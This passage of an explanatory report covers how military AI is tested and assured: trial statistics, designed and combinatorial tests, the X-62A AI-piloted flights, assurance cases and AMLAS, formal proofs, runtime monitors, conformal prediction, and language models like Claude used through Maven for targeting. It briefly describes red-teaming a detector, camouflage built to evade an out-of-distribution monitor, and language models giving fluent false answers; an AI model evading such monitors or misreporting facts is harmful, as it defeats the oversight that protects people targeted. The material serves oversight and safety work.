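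Retraining also complicates testing, because each new version is, strictly speaking, a new system. Training involves random choices, so even retraining on the same data can produce a different model. Suppliers retrained Maven's models during the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, and nobody could have run thousands of new trials for each version.

Testers can run fewer new trials if they combine evidence from earlier ones. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes work on Bayesian methods that pool results from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests, so that forces can field systems sooner. In a simple version, testers give each earlier trial a weight. If a detector completed 200 developmental trials without a failure and each counts as half an operational trial,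 the 99 percent claim requires 199 more clean trials instead of 299. But the weight is a judgement about how similar the two kinds of trial are. After heavy retraining or a move to a new country, the right weight might be close to zero, and a program office under time pressure has an incentive to set it higher.

### Choosing the cases

Because trials are expensive, testers try to learn as much as possible from each one. In a designed experiment, they vary several factors in a balanced way. For example, two kinds of weather, two viewing angles and two backgrounds make eight combinations. If testers fly 40 trials of each, they can compare 160 trials in clear weather with 160 in snow, and use the same 320 trials to compare the angles and the backgrounds.

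Testers have to assume that performance changes smoothly between the points they test. This works for aircraft, except at known points such as the speed of sound, where behaviour changes abruptly. Machine-learning models can change abruptly anywhere, and the Department of Defense notes that no theory predicts where. A detector that finds 90 percent of launchers from a 20-degree angle and 80 percent from 60 degrees may find only 50 percent from 40 degrees. The guidebook therefore warns that designed experiments tend to miss the worst cases and make these systems look more predictable than they are.

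Combinatorial testing checks for failures that occur only when two or more conditions coincide, such as snow and a low sun. Ten factors with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of settings. These tests can reveal that a pair causes failures, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often, because a pair may appear in only one test, and one trial without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent.

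Testers can also digitally add blur or sensor noise to real images until the detector fails, which shows how much of each it tolerates. But a thousand blurred copies of one photograph still show one truck on one road, so they don't count as a thousand trials. The method also covers only the effects that somebody thought to simulate.

A red team, by contrast, looks for failures and uses each result to choose the next attempt. Automated tools can also do this, although those in the guidebook all need an approved simulation. If a red team finds 30 ways to make the detector mark a bus as a launcher, the developers know what to fix, but they do not know how often any of the 30 will occur in use. A random sample estimates how often failures occur, but it may well contain none of the 30. The Pentagon's guidance therefore calls for separate measures of average and worst-case performance. Results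 also need to be reported by subgroup, for the same reason as in testing for bias, and this uses up trials quickly, as with the ten conditions.

Finally, testers need to know how well people do the same task, and small differences take a lot of data to detect. In the 18th Airborne Corps's comparison with Maven, soldiers were right 84 percent of the time. If software were right 80 percent of the time, a test would need around 1,440 images for each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The comparison should also include soldiers using the software, because together they can do worse than either would alone if the soldiers trust the software in the wrong cases.

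### The tools

Pentagon programmes have often built their own test software, which doesn't work with anyone else's, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*. JATIC, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, is CDAO's programme to replace this software with shared tools, several of them open source. OpenTeams, a software company, describes the main ones. DataEval finds duplicates and outliers in a dataset and measures statistical differences between training and operational data. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) degrades images in realistic ways, and XAITK makes saliency maps, though such maps have drawbacks. Another component stores the results so that testers can compare versions.

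NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* describes another tool, MAITE, which provides a standard way to connect a model to these tests. A team testing the launcher detector could remove repeated frames with DataEval, connect the detector through MAITE and run it on images that NRTK has degraded step by step. The team can repeat this process for each new version from the supplier with little extra work. But the tools can't identify which conditions matter to the mission, and a measured difference between two sets of images doesn't show whether the detector will fail on the new images.

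In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software into which testers could plug any contractor's AI and get results in a consistent form. The project, called MYSTIC DEPOT, is for both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies (DefenseScoop, 2026). The harness should test new models on mission-specific tasks as soon as the models are released. According to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), it must also assess whether people and AI together do better than either alone, which standard model tests don't measure.

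A test harness still needs good tests. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* found that only about 2 percent of AI benchmarks concern defence, and most of those cover text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. CSIS argues that what is missing is a maintained collection of tests based on actual military work.

Quick, cheap testing also makes it easier to mistake luck for reliability. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions of a model, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent, and each takes a fresh 299-trial test. Each version has a 5 percent chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If the supplier then sells that version as proven, the buyer has learned almost nothing from the test. Testers can guard against this by recording every attempt and retesting the version that passed on new data.

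### From simulator to fighter jet

Simulation allows far more trials than any force could fly, but a million simulated flights without a failure limit the likely failure rate only in the simulator. The best-known public attempt to move AI pilots from simulation to real flight used the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter with safety pilots on board, in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that AI pilots that had fought simulated dogfights flew the real aircraft in December 2022, less than three years after the simulated work began.

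The team made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the team practised defensive manoeuvres first and made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. A separate Air Force Research Laboratory team flew other AI agents on the X-62A in the same December 2022 test series. An official from that team said flying the agents was critical for checking how real flight differed from the simulator. The laboratory's team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours, largely because the aircraft has a separate safety system.

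The safety pilots never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. This is an achievement, since a dogfight leaves little margin for a bad decision, but the sample is small. If all 21 flights count as clean independent trials, the upper bound on the rate of flights needing a takeover is 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That figure is optimistic, because the software kept changing and the later flights tested a different system from the earlier ones. Edwards says the programme proved that such AI can be used safely in aerospace. The flights show that this is possible, but establishing how reliably it can be done would take many more flights with one fixed version.

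The Air Force has not disclosed who won the dogfights, so they provide no public evidence that AI flies better than a human pilot. The dogfights also didn't test whether software can identify enemy aircraft, the task at which the Patriot batteries failed.

Newer flights have tested a longer chain, from sensor to manoeuvre. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the Air Force Test Pilot School ran two short programmes at once in April 2026. In one, HAVE HEAT, an infrared sensor supplied live target data to the AI, which carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. That account doesn't give the number of failed attempts. If there were none, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 11 percent if each intercept is counted as a trial,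 or 31 percent if each flight is.

More flights would narrow these bounds. Test ranges wrote many of their safety rules for crewed aircraft, and CNAS suggests that ranges could allow more flights if the rules accounted for the different risks of uncrewed systems, where a crash may cost money but would not kill a pilot.

### What has changed since 2023

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) treated the Air Force's difficulties as a matter of authority as well as technique. It recommended that the Secretary of the Air Force put a general or senior civilian with experience in both AI and testing in charge of AI testing, with the power to make changes. That person would define the responsibilities of the test organisations and the units using the software. The report also reached sobering technical conclusions about backdoors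 and the trade-offs of making systems robust.

The Pentagon has since filled much of the gap in written guidance with the manual, the guidebook and a companion volume on systems that act without an operator, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no newer general guide to testing AI up to April 2026, but it does not list the companion volume either.

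The technical problem has changed much less. The 2025 guidebook acknowledges at the start that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. The department also requires formal approval of the data behind each model, but it had issued no instructions on how to comply when the guidebook came out. The operational-testing manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until suitable procedures mature. It also excludes reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI pilots in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. This leaves the fastest-advancing kinds of AI without detailed rules for operational tests.

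CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Pentagon has also halved its operational test office, as Heidy Khlaaf points out in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The new guidance calls for more frequent tests and more specialised testers, so it will be harder to follow with fewer people.

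### Is combat the best test?

Some would say that all this effort is misplaced because combat is the only test that counts, and they have a point. Only a war has the real enemy, the real weather and frightened, exhausted users, and no test range had prepared Maven for Ukrainian snow and burnt-out tanks. A force that waits for 2,990 clean trials may also lose soldiers whom an imperfect detector would have saved. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) favours learning by rapid iteration. One of its projects, Swarm Forge, is meant to "discover, test, and scale" new ways of fighting with and against AI, though this can be done in exercises as well as in combat.

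But a test needs a known correct answer, and combat often doesn't provide one, especially for the launchers that a detector misses. The cases also aren't a fair sample, because commanders will tend to use the software where they expect it to work, so it may build up a good record on the easy cases. If a unit does well, nobody knows how it would have done without the software.

The harm done by discovering failures through operational use can be estimated. If software causes a wrongful strike in 1 percent of uses, a force has to use it about 299 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. By then it should expect to have made about three. If investigators find out about only one wrongful strike in five, the force needs about 1,500 uses for the same chance of detecting one, and should expect about 15 wrongful strikes over those uses. Most of the harm falls on people who never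 agreed to take part in the test.

Evidence from combat also goes out of date when the enemy adapts or the supplier retrains the model. It is valuable for finding conditions that the testers overlooked, but it can't replace testing beforehand, because a force needs some idea of the failure rate before deciding whether to accept the risk.

An army can get some of the benefit with much less harm by first running new software in the background. The detector processes live video from the war, but nobody sees its boxes until the analysts have made their own decisions. Testers then compare the boxes with those decisions and investigate the disagreements. This tests the detector on real snow and real camouflage without its false boxes getting anyone killed. But the analysts will have made mistakes too, and the comparison doesn't show how they would behave with the boxes on their screens.

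## What do assurance cases, formal proofs and runtime monitoring add?

Somebody has to decide whether the figures from tests and background trials justify using a detector in a particular place for a particular job. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision. Formal proofs and runtime monitoring are meant to deal with inputs that no test included. All three come from older kinds of safety engineering, and they are much better at keeping a drone from hitting a hill than at making sure it labels a milk tanker correctly.

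### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. A claim states what must be true for the system to be acceptable, and the evidence is what people have observed of the system. The argument, which is easy to leave out, explains why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in use. For example, a recall of 90 percent on test images is evidence, but it supports a claim about the system's performance this winter only if there is reason to think the test images resemble this winter's.

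Kapusta and colleagues propose the same top claim for every military AI system: within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The defined scope is the system's operating envelope, meaning the conditions and tasks for which somebody has approved it. For a vehicle detector on a surveillance drone, the envelope might be daylight, no snow or fog, open country, one type of camera and an altitude of 1 to 3 kilometres, with an analyst checking every box. The top claim might be that, within this envelope, the detector helps analysts find military vehicles without an unacceptable risk that they report a civilian one as military. An invented case could support it like this:

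| Sub-claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the images represent the area | Counts by vehicle type, season and terrain; second labeller's checks | The counts match a recent survey of local traffic |
| **Robustness:** recall stays above 80% throughout the envelope | Separate results for each altitude, light level and terrain | Recall doesn't drop abruptly between the tested conditions |
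| **Operator use:** analysts reject 95% of false boxes | Trial with 30 ordinary analysts | Analysts in the field have as much time as those in the trial |

Suppose the analysts in the trial had 60 seconds per box, and analysts in the field have only 10 now. The trial result is still true, but it no longer supports the sub-claim. The top claim then fails too, because the detector produces false boxes and the case relied on analysts to catch them.

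Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. The missing 50 seconds are an undercutting defeater, which breaks the link between evidence and claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a report that analysts last week accepted a tanker as a launcher. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as mistakes in the trial's answer key.

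Writing down an assurance case makes it easier to see which of its claims a change affects. Kapusta and colleagues make approval conditional on the system still being used within the envelope, and call for reassessment at regular intervals and after major changes. But *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) points out that forces buy platforms over decades, while the AI models on them may need updates within days or hours. Nobody can redo a whole assurance case at that pace. The paper proposes certifying changes incrementally, and sets 2027 to 2029 as the period for demonstrating how to do it.

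Machine learning also makes it harder to argue that a system meets its requirements. For ordinary software, engineers divide a requirement into smaller ones until they can trace each to particular lines of code. *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the British defence ministry's directive on AI, acknowledges that this traceability is often lost in machine learning. No line of code contains the rule for recognising a "launcher", so the assurance case has to rely on the training data and test results.

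### The AMLAS method

The best-developed method for building such a case is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, first set it out at the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate its six stages with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs:

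1. **Scoping.** Safety engineers work out what the car needs from the detector, whatever technology it uses. It must detect signs within 80 metres in 95 percent of frames, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. **Requirements.** The team translates these needs into measures that suit a trained model. Here, mean average precision must be at least 0.90, including in stated amounts of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.
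3. **Data.** The team specifies data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, then checks whether the images meet the specification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train many candidate models and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false ones. They record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the model independently of its development, on images that deliberately include too many hard cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. It adds formal proofs where it can.
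6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model on the car's own computer, which may store the weights less precisely, and rerun the tests. They also plan how to monitor the model in use.

At each stage, the team fills in a template argument with its own claims and evidence. The whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system for cars.

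Needs are hard to translate into numbers. If "95 percent of frames" is an average over all signs, a detector could meet the requirement while never detecting one sign in twenty. A launcher detector could likewise meet it and never find one rare type of launcher. Mean average precision combines several kinds of error, so a score of 0.90 doesn't guarantee that the model meets all three of the car's requirements. Paterson and colleagues say that developers have to show this separately. The six conditions in stage 2 have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations, far more than anyone could test thoroughly.

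Documented defence use of AMLAS is mostly British. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) lists AMLAS among the guidance to consider when certifying military aircraft. *JSP 936 Part 1* calls for the same four properties of data as AMLAS, but takes them from an earlier survey that two of AMLAS's developers co-wrote. Murali, a safety engineer at the defence company Thales, aligned the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and made it stricter as the systems became more autonomous. Murali presented this work in a conference talk, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026).

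British defence takes the method seriously, but there is no published evidence that it has made a military detector safer. Paterson and colleagues are still studying how feasible and effective it is, and AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples. The aviation authority's notice concerns AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It would probably not cover a detector that only labels vehicles for an analyst, although that detector's mistakes could also kill people.

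### Do the authors argue towards approval?

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. A recent safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, had concluded that the aircraft was safe. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the official inquiry, describes how the safety case went wrong. The defence ministry had left it entirely to the manufacturers. The engineers and crews at the Nimrods' home base took no part in it, and very few knew it existed. About 40 percent of the risks remained open or badly mitigated, including the one that led to the fire, yet officials signed the case off during a PowerPoint session.

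Haddon-Cave's main criticism is that people write safety cases to show that a system is safe instead of looking for what could make it unsafe, which turns the cases into "self-fulfilling prophesies". Military AI is at least as exposed to this problem, because the supplier usually has the data and expertise to write the case and also wants the sale. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues lets a system's developers set the criteria that others will use to judge it, and it prescribes no level of performance or risk. That makes it flexible, but a developer could choose only claims that it can already support.

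Length can also hide a weakness, since a reviewer of a very long case could easily miss the page that mentions the analysts' 60 seconds. Haddon-Cave wanted cases to be succinct and "document-lite", which is hard to reconcile with 34 pieces of evidence. He wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable, but he wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for operators and maintainers, and to rename them "Risk Cases".

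The usual response to the criticism is to make challenge part of the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks those writing a case to search for defeaters from the start and record how they dealt with them, because outside reviewers tend to arrive late. They can also write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that a case is incomplete until its team has refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Enforcing that rule for the Nimrod would have delayed approval because risks were still open.

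However, a manager in a hurry could accept every doubt. It helps to record who accepted each one and why, but Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers in *Defeater Cards* and concluded that people document defeaters in ad hoc and inconsistent ways. Their proposed card records who raised a doubt, where it applies, what the team did about it and what risk remains. They have tried it on two case studies, one involving a small drone, but haven't yet studied whether it helps users.

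A team can also only address the defeaters that someone thinks of. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, advises that a team with no negative evidence probably hasn't looked hard enough. An independent reviewer is more likely to look, but needs access to the data and the authority to delay approval. If a targeting system is secret, few people outside the programme will have either.

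### What a formal proof can establish

A million successful tests leave open what a network will do with the next image. Formal verification instead proves that a property holds for every input in a defined region, which can contain infinitely many images. For image networks, the property is usually local robustness. If $x_0$ is a picture of a launcher, the proof has to show that

$$\min_{\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \Bigl[ z_{\text{launcher}}(x) - \max_{k \neq \text{launcher}} z_k(x) \Bigr] > 0$$

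"Launcher" keeps the highest raw score as long as no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The voting method used against printed patches proves a similar property for a different set of changes.

A toy network with two pixels shows how such a proof works and why the computation grows large. The first pixel, $x_1$, lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second, $x_2$, between 0.1 and 0.3. One unit of the network computes $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ and another computes $\max(0,\, x_1)$. The launcher's lead is the first result minus the second.

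A quick method calculates a range for each unit separately. The first lies between 0.5 and 1.1 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, so the method can only show that the lead is at least $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, and the proof fails. But both units depend on $x_1$, and the lead is actually $x_1 - x_2$, which never falls below 0.1. The property is therefore true, but the quick method is too crude to prove it.

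An exact method keeps track of these links, but each undecided unit can be at zero or above it, and in the worst case the method has to examine every combination. A hundred undecided units have $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$. Good software rules most of them out early, but Paterson and colleagues write that many networks used in industry are still too large for exact guarantees to be computed.

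Proofs work best for small networks whose inputs have a clear meaning. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks that advise a drone on how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 hidden units and took five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Engineers could therefore write requirements in terms of these inputs, for example that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

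Nobody can write an equivalent requirement for "tank" in pixels. It would have to include tanks from every angle, under nets, half hidden or covered in mud, and exclude every tractor. Engineers use machine learning because they can't write that rule. Proofs about images therefore start from labelled pictures and show that certain alterations don't change the label the model assigns.

Researchers have made the changes more realistic. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues use a tool called DeepCert, which represents fog by a formula with an adjustable thickness. In a simple version of such a formula, each pixel is a blend of its original value and grey:

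$$x_\varepsilon = (1 - \varepsilon)\,x_0 + \varepsilon\, g$$

Their illustrative detector meets its requirement until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5. A proof of this kind covers every fog thickness up to the limit, including those that testers would have skipped. But it covers only fog that behaves like the formula, and real fog is thicker in front of distant objects. It also covers only the images in the verification set, so a proof about 500 photographs of launchers doesn't apply to a milk tanker that isn't in any of them.

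### Assured Autonomy and current practice

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in the late 2010s, looked for ways to assure systems with learned components both before and during use. According to the survey *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), a Boeing team in the programme implemented runtime monitoring in a flight simulator. Runtime monitoring checks during operation whether a system meets its specifications. It takes much less effort than a formal proof because it examines only what is happening at the moment, but it may find a problem too late to prevent harm.

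Paterson and colleagues describe similar work by Denney and Pai on uncrewed aircraft that use neural networks to taxi. Denney and Pai's system has indicators of trouble and defined ways to recover from it. Taxiing is a favourable case because the aircraft is slow, its correct position is measurable and stopping is usually safe. Tests in a simulator can show that a monitor and a network work together, but how often the monitor misses a problem can only be measured in real use.

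British guidance from 2025 relies more on limiting what AI can do than on proving that it works correctly. The Military Aviation Authority says it can't yet prescribe how to resolve the assurance problems of AI when the rest of the system's design provides no protection. For early uses, it recommends models that stay fixed after training, a defined operating envelope and safety monitors built by traditional methods. It warns that systems that keep adapting in service would be very hard to certify.

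*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey of AI in telecommunications, treats this kind of protection as established for systems with learned controllers. It lists tracking the assumptions behind each decision when many controllers affect one another as an open research problem. Sofia and colleagues add that, for defence, methods proven in cars and factories still need validation against jamming and a deliberate opponent.

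### A simple system that can take over

Runtime assurance puts a trusted simple controller alongside a complex one that nobody can fully verify. A monitor watches for danger, and a switch decides which controller is in charge, as *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16, which the US Air Force has flown since 2014, uses the same principle. It protects human pilots who have passed out or lost their bearings, but the design would work equally well with an AI pilot:

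1. The pilot flies the aircraft as usual.
2. The monitor repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an emergency climb shortly afterwards, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain.
3. As long as the climb would clear the ground by a set margin, the pilot stays in control.
4. When the margin is about to disappear, the switch hands control to a simple autopilot, which rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.
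5. Once the path is clear, the pilot gets control back.

For flat ground, a simplified switching rule is to take over when the height falls to

$$h = v t \sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{a}(1 - \cos\gamma) + m$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\gamma$ the angle of the dive, $t$ the time needed to roll upright, $a$ the upward acceleration and $m$ the margin. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, with one second to roll, an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared and a margin of 50 metres, the switch acts at $100 + 134 + 50 = 284$ metres. A larger margin is safer, but the system would then interrupt intentional low flying, and pilots might turn it off.

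The rule doesn't depend on how the AI pilot makes decisions, so the pilot can be completely opaque. Engineers only have to verify the monitor, the switch and one manoeuvre, and make sure that the parts don't fail together. Suppose the AI pilot does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such case in 100. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 100,000 hours. But if both rely on one altimeter, which gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 10,000 hours, the altimeter alone causes an accident about once in 10,000 hours, ten times as often. An outdated terrain map used by both would also be a shared weakness.

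The same approach can keep a drone inside a permitted area or prevent it from releasing a weapon without a valid code. It is much less helpful for the detector's labels, because a monitor can't check whether "launcher" is the wrong label the way it can measure height, and no simple trusted program can recognise launchers in the detector's place. The usual fallback is a person, who needs enough time and a second source of information to do better than the detector. If analysts are already short of time, switching to them makes the shortage worse.

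### Noticing an unfamiliar image

A monitor can at least check whether the detector is still working in familiar conditions. Some parts of the operating envelope, such as altitude, location and time of day, are easy to check directly. For the image itself, a common method uses the list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, that the network computes just before its final scores. The software measures how far this list is from those of the training images:

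$$D(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x) - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average list for the training images, and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together. A difference counts for more if the training images vary little in that respect. Engineers might set the alarm at a distance that only 5 percent of familiar images exceed.

That still means 500 false alarms in a search of 10,000 familiar image tiles. The method is more informative about a whole batch. Among 1,000 familiar images from separate flights, the monitor should give about 50 alarms, usually between 36 and 64. If it gives 200, something has changed, and the commander has good reason to suspect the detector before anyone knows which labels are wrong. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) combines a monitor of this kind with other information to forecast how dependable a system will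 be.

However, the detector can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar-looking one. Fresh snow may set off alarms even though the labels stay correct. A milk tanker may set off no alarm, because the network learned only the features that separate launchers from trucks and buses, and the tanker may look like an ordinary launcher on those features. An enemy who knows the method can also design camouflage that keeps $D(x)$ low.

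### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, deals with uncertainty by giving a set of possible labels instead of one. Engineers first take $n$ labelled images that played no part in training. For each, they calculate how badly the model did as $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$, where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the share it gave to the correct label. They sort these scores and choose the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the cutoff $\hat{q}$. For a new image, the software shows every label that passes the cutoff:

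$$C(x) = \{\,k : 1 - p_k(x) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the system includes every label with a share of at least 0.08. A vehicle with shares of 0.84 for launcher, 0.11 for truck and 0.04 for bus appears on the screen as "launcher or truck", so an analyst knows to look again.

The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$:

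$$\Pr\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This holds however poor or overconfident the model is, although a poor model will produce large sets. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90.

The guarantee holds only on average over all images. If nine vehicles in ten are trucks and the rest are launchers, the sets could include the right label for 95 percent of trucks and only 45 percent of launchers and still reach 90 percent overall. Engineers can fix this by choosing a separate cutoff for each class, if they have enough labelled images of launchers. The guarantee then also holds when launchers become more or less common, as in the quiet district, provided that launchers and trucks look the same as before.

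The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, which means that all orders of the old images and the new one are equally probable. Distribution shift breaks this. If the 99 images show dry ground and the new one shows snow, its score will probably be among the worst. The same quantity that limited the difference between test and field error limits the loss here:

$$\Pr_Q\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha - \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

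If the difference between the two distributions is 0.3, a 90 percent guarantee falls to 60 percent, and if they don't overlap, there is no guarantee. Neighbouring video frames can also break exchangeability, since they aren't independent. For the milk tanker, the set can't contain the correct label, because "tanker" isn't among the labels.

An army could combine several of these methods, since they address different problems and rest on different assumptions:

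| Method | Problem it addresses | Assumption it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance case | Scattered evidence and unstated reasoning | The argument connects the test conditions to actual use |
| AMLAS | Gaps between a system's safety needs and its data, model and tests | The team has found the hazards and turned them into the right measures |
| Independent challenge and defeaters | Authors who argue towards approval | Challengers have access, skill and the power to delay |
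| Formal verification | Failures between the tested inputs | The formula describes the changes that matter, and the network is small enough |
| Runtime assurance | Dangerous actions by a controller nobody can verify | Danger is measurable in time, and the fallback is safe |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Unnoticed departure from the training conditions | Images that cause errors also look unusual to the network |
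| Conformal prediction | A single label that hides uncertainty | New images are exchangeable with the labelled ones, and the right label is on the list |

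## Can language models and agents be assured for military use?

Conformal prediction needs a fixed list of possible labels, and automatic collision avoidance needs a danger that instruments can measure, such as height above the ground. A language model asked to suggest ways of cutting off an enemy brigade has neither. Its answer can be any text, several answers may be good, and a bad one can be as well written as a good one. Armed forces already use such models to prepare decisions about targets.

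### Claude in Maven, and Agent Network

According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran campaign. Klare reports that after a strike, the combined system could review damage assessments and produce a new target list within minutes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's other uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Public accounts of the campaign don't separate Claude's contribution from those of Maven's image models or existing target lists.

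In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, so several suppliers' models may now do this work. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). That saves time but leaves users with fewer separate systems to compare.

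The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The companies involved include Palantir and Lumbra, a firm led by former soldiers and intelligence staff. The Department of War promises rigorous testing in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, and says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". But an agent that reduces thousands of reports to four options strongly influences the decision, even when a commander makes it.

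There is no public evidence yet of how well Agent Network works. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, and had made no statement about their status by mid-August. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official who doesn't work on the project described great enthusiasm for agents across the department but conceded that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

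### What changes with a general-purpose model

A vehicle detector has one task, so testers can collect pictures of vehicles and count its errors. A language model in a headquarters may translate a radio message, summarise 40 reports and rank a list of bridges within the same hour. A good score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how well the model will do the others.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. It writes one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it computes a raw score for every possible next fragment, divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, and converts them into probabilities with the same formula that produced the launcher's 0.84. It then picks a fragment at random according to those probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible continuations, "delay" with a score of 2 and "attack" with a score of 1. At a temperature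 of 1, the model writes "delay" 73 percent of the time and "attack" 27 percent. At 0.5, it writes "delay" 88 percent of the time and "attack" 12 percent. Every later word depends on the earlier ones, so one different word near the start can lead to a different plan.

A fluent answer can also be false. Training rewards likely text, and the model doesn't check that text against the facts as it writes. If someone asks who commands a battalion that the training data never mentioned, the model still assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the most likely words may form a plausible name. Developers train models to decline such questions, with varying success. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. They don't date the scores or name the models, so the figures are a poor guide to how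 often the models that armed forces use now give false answers. No public figure exists for the language models in Maven.

Any such rate also depends on how often the model declines to answer. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong has erred on 25 percent of its answers, but on 10 percent of the questions. An intelligence officer needs both numbers, because a model could avoid every false statement by never answering.

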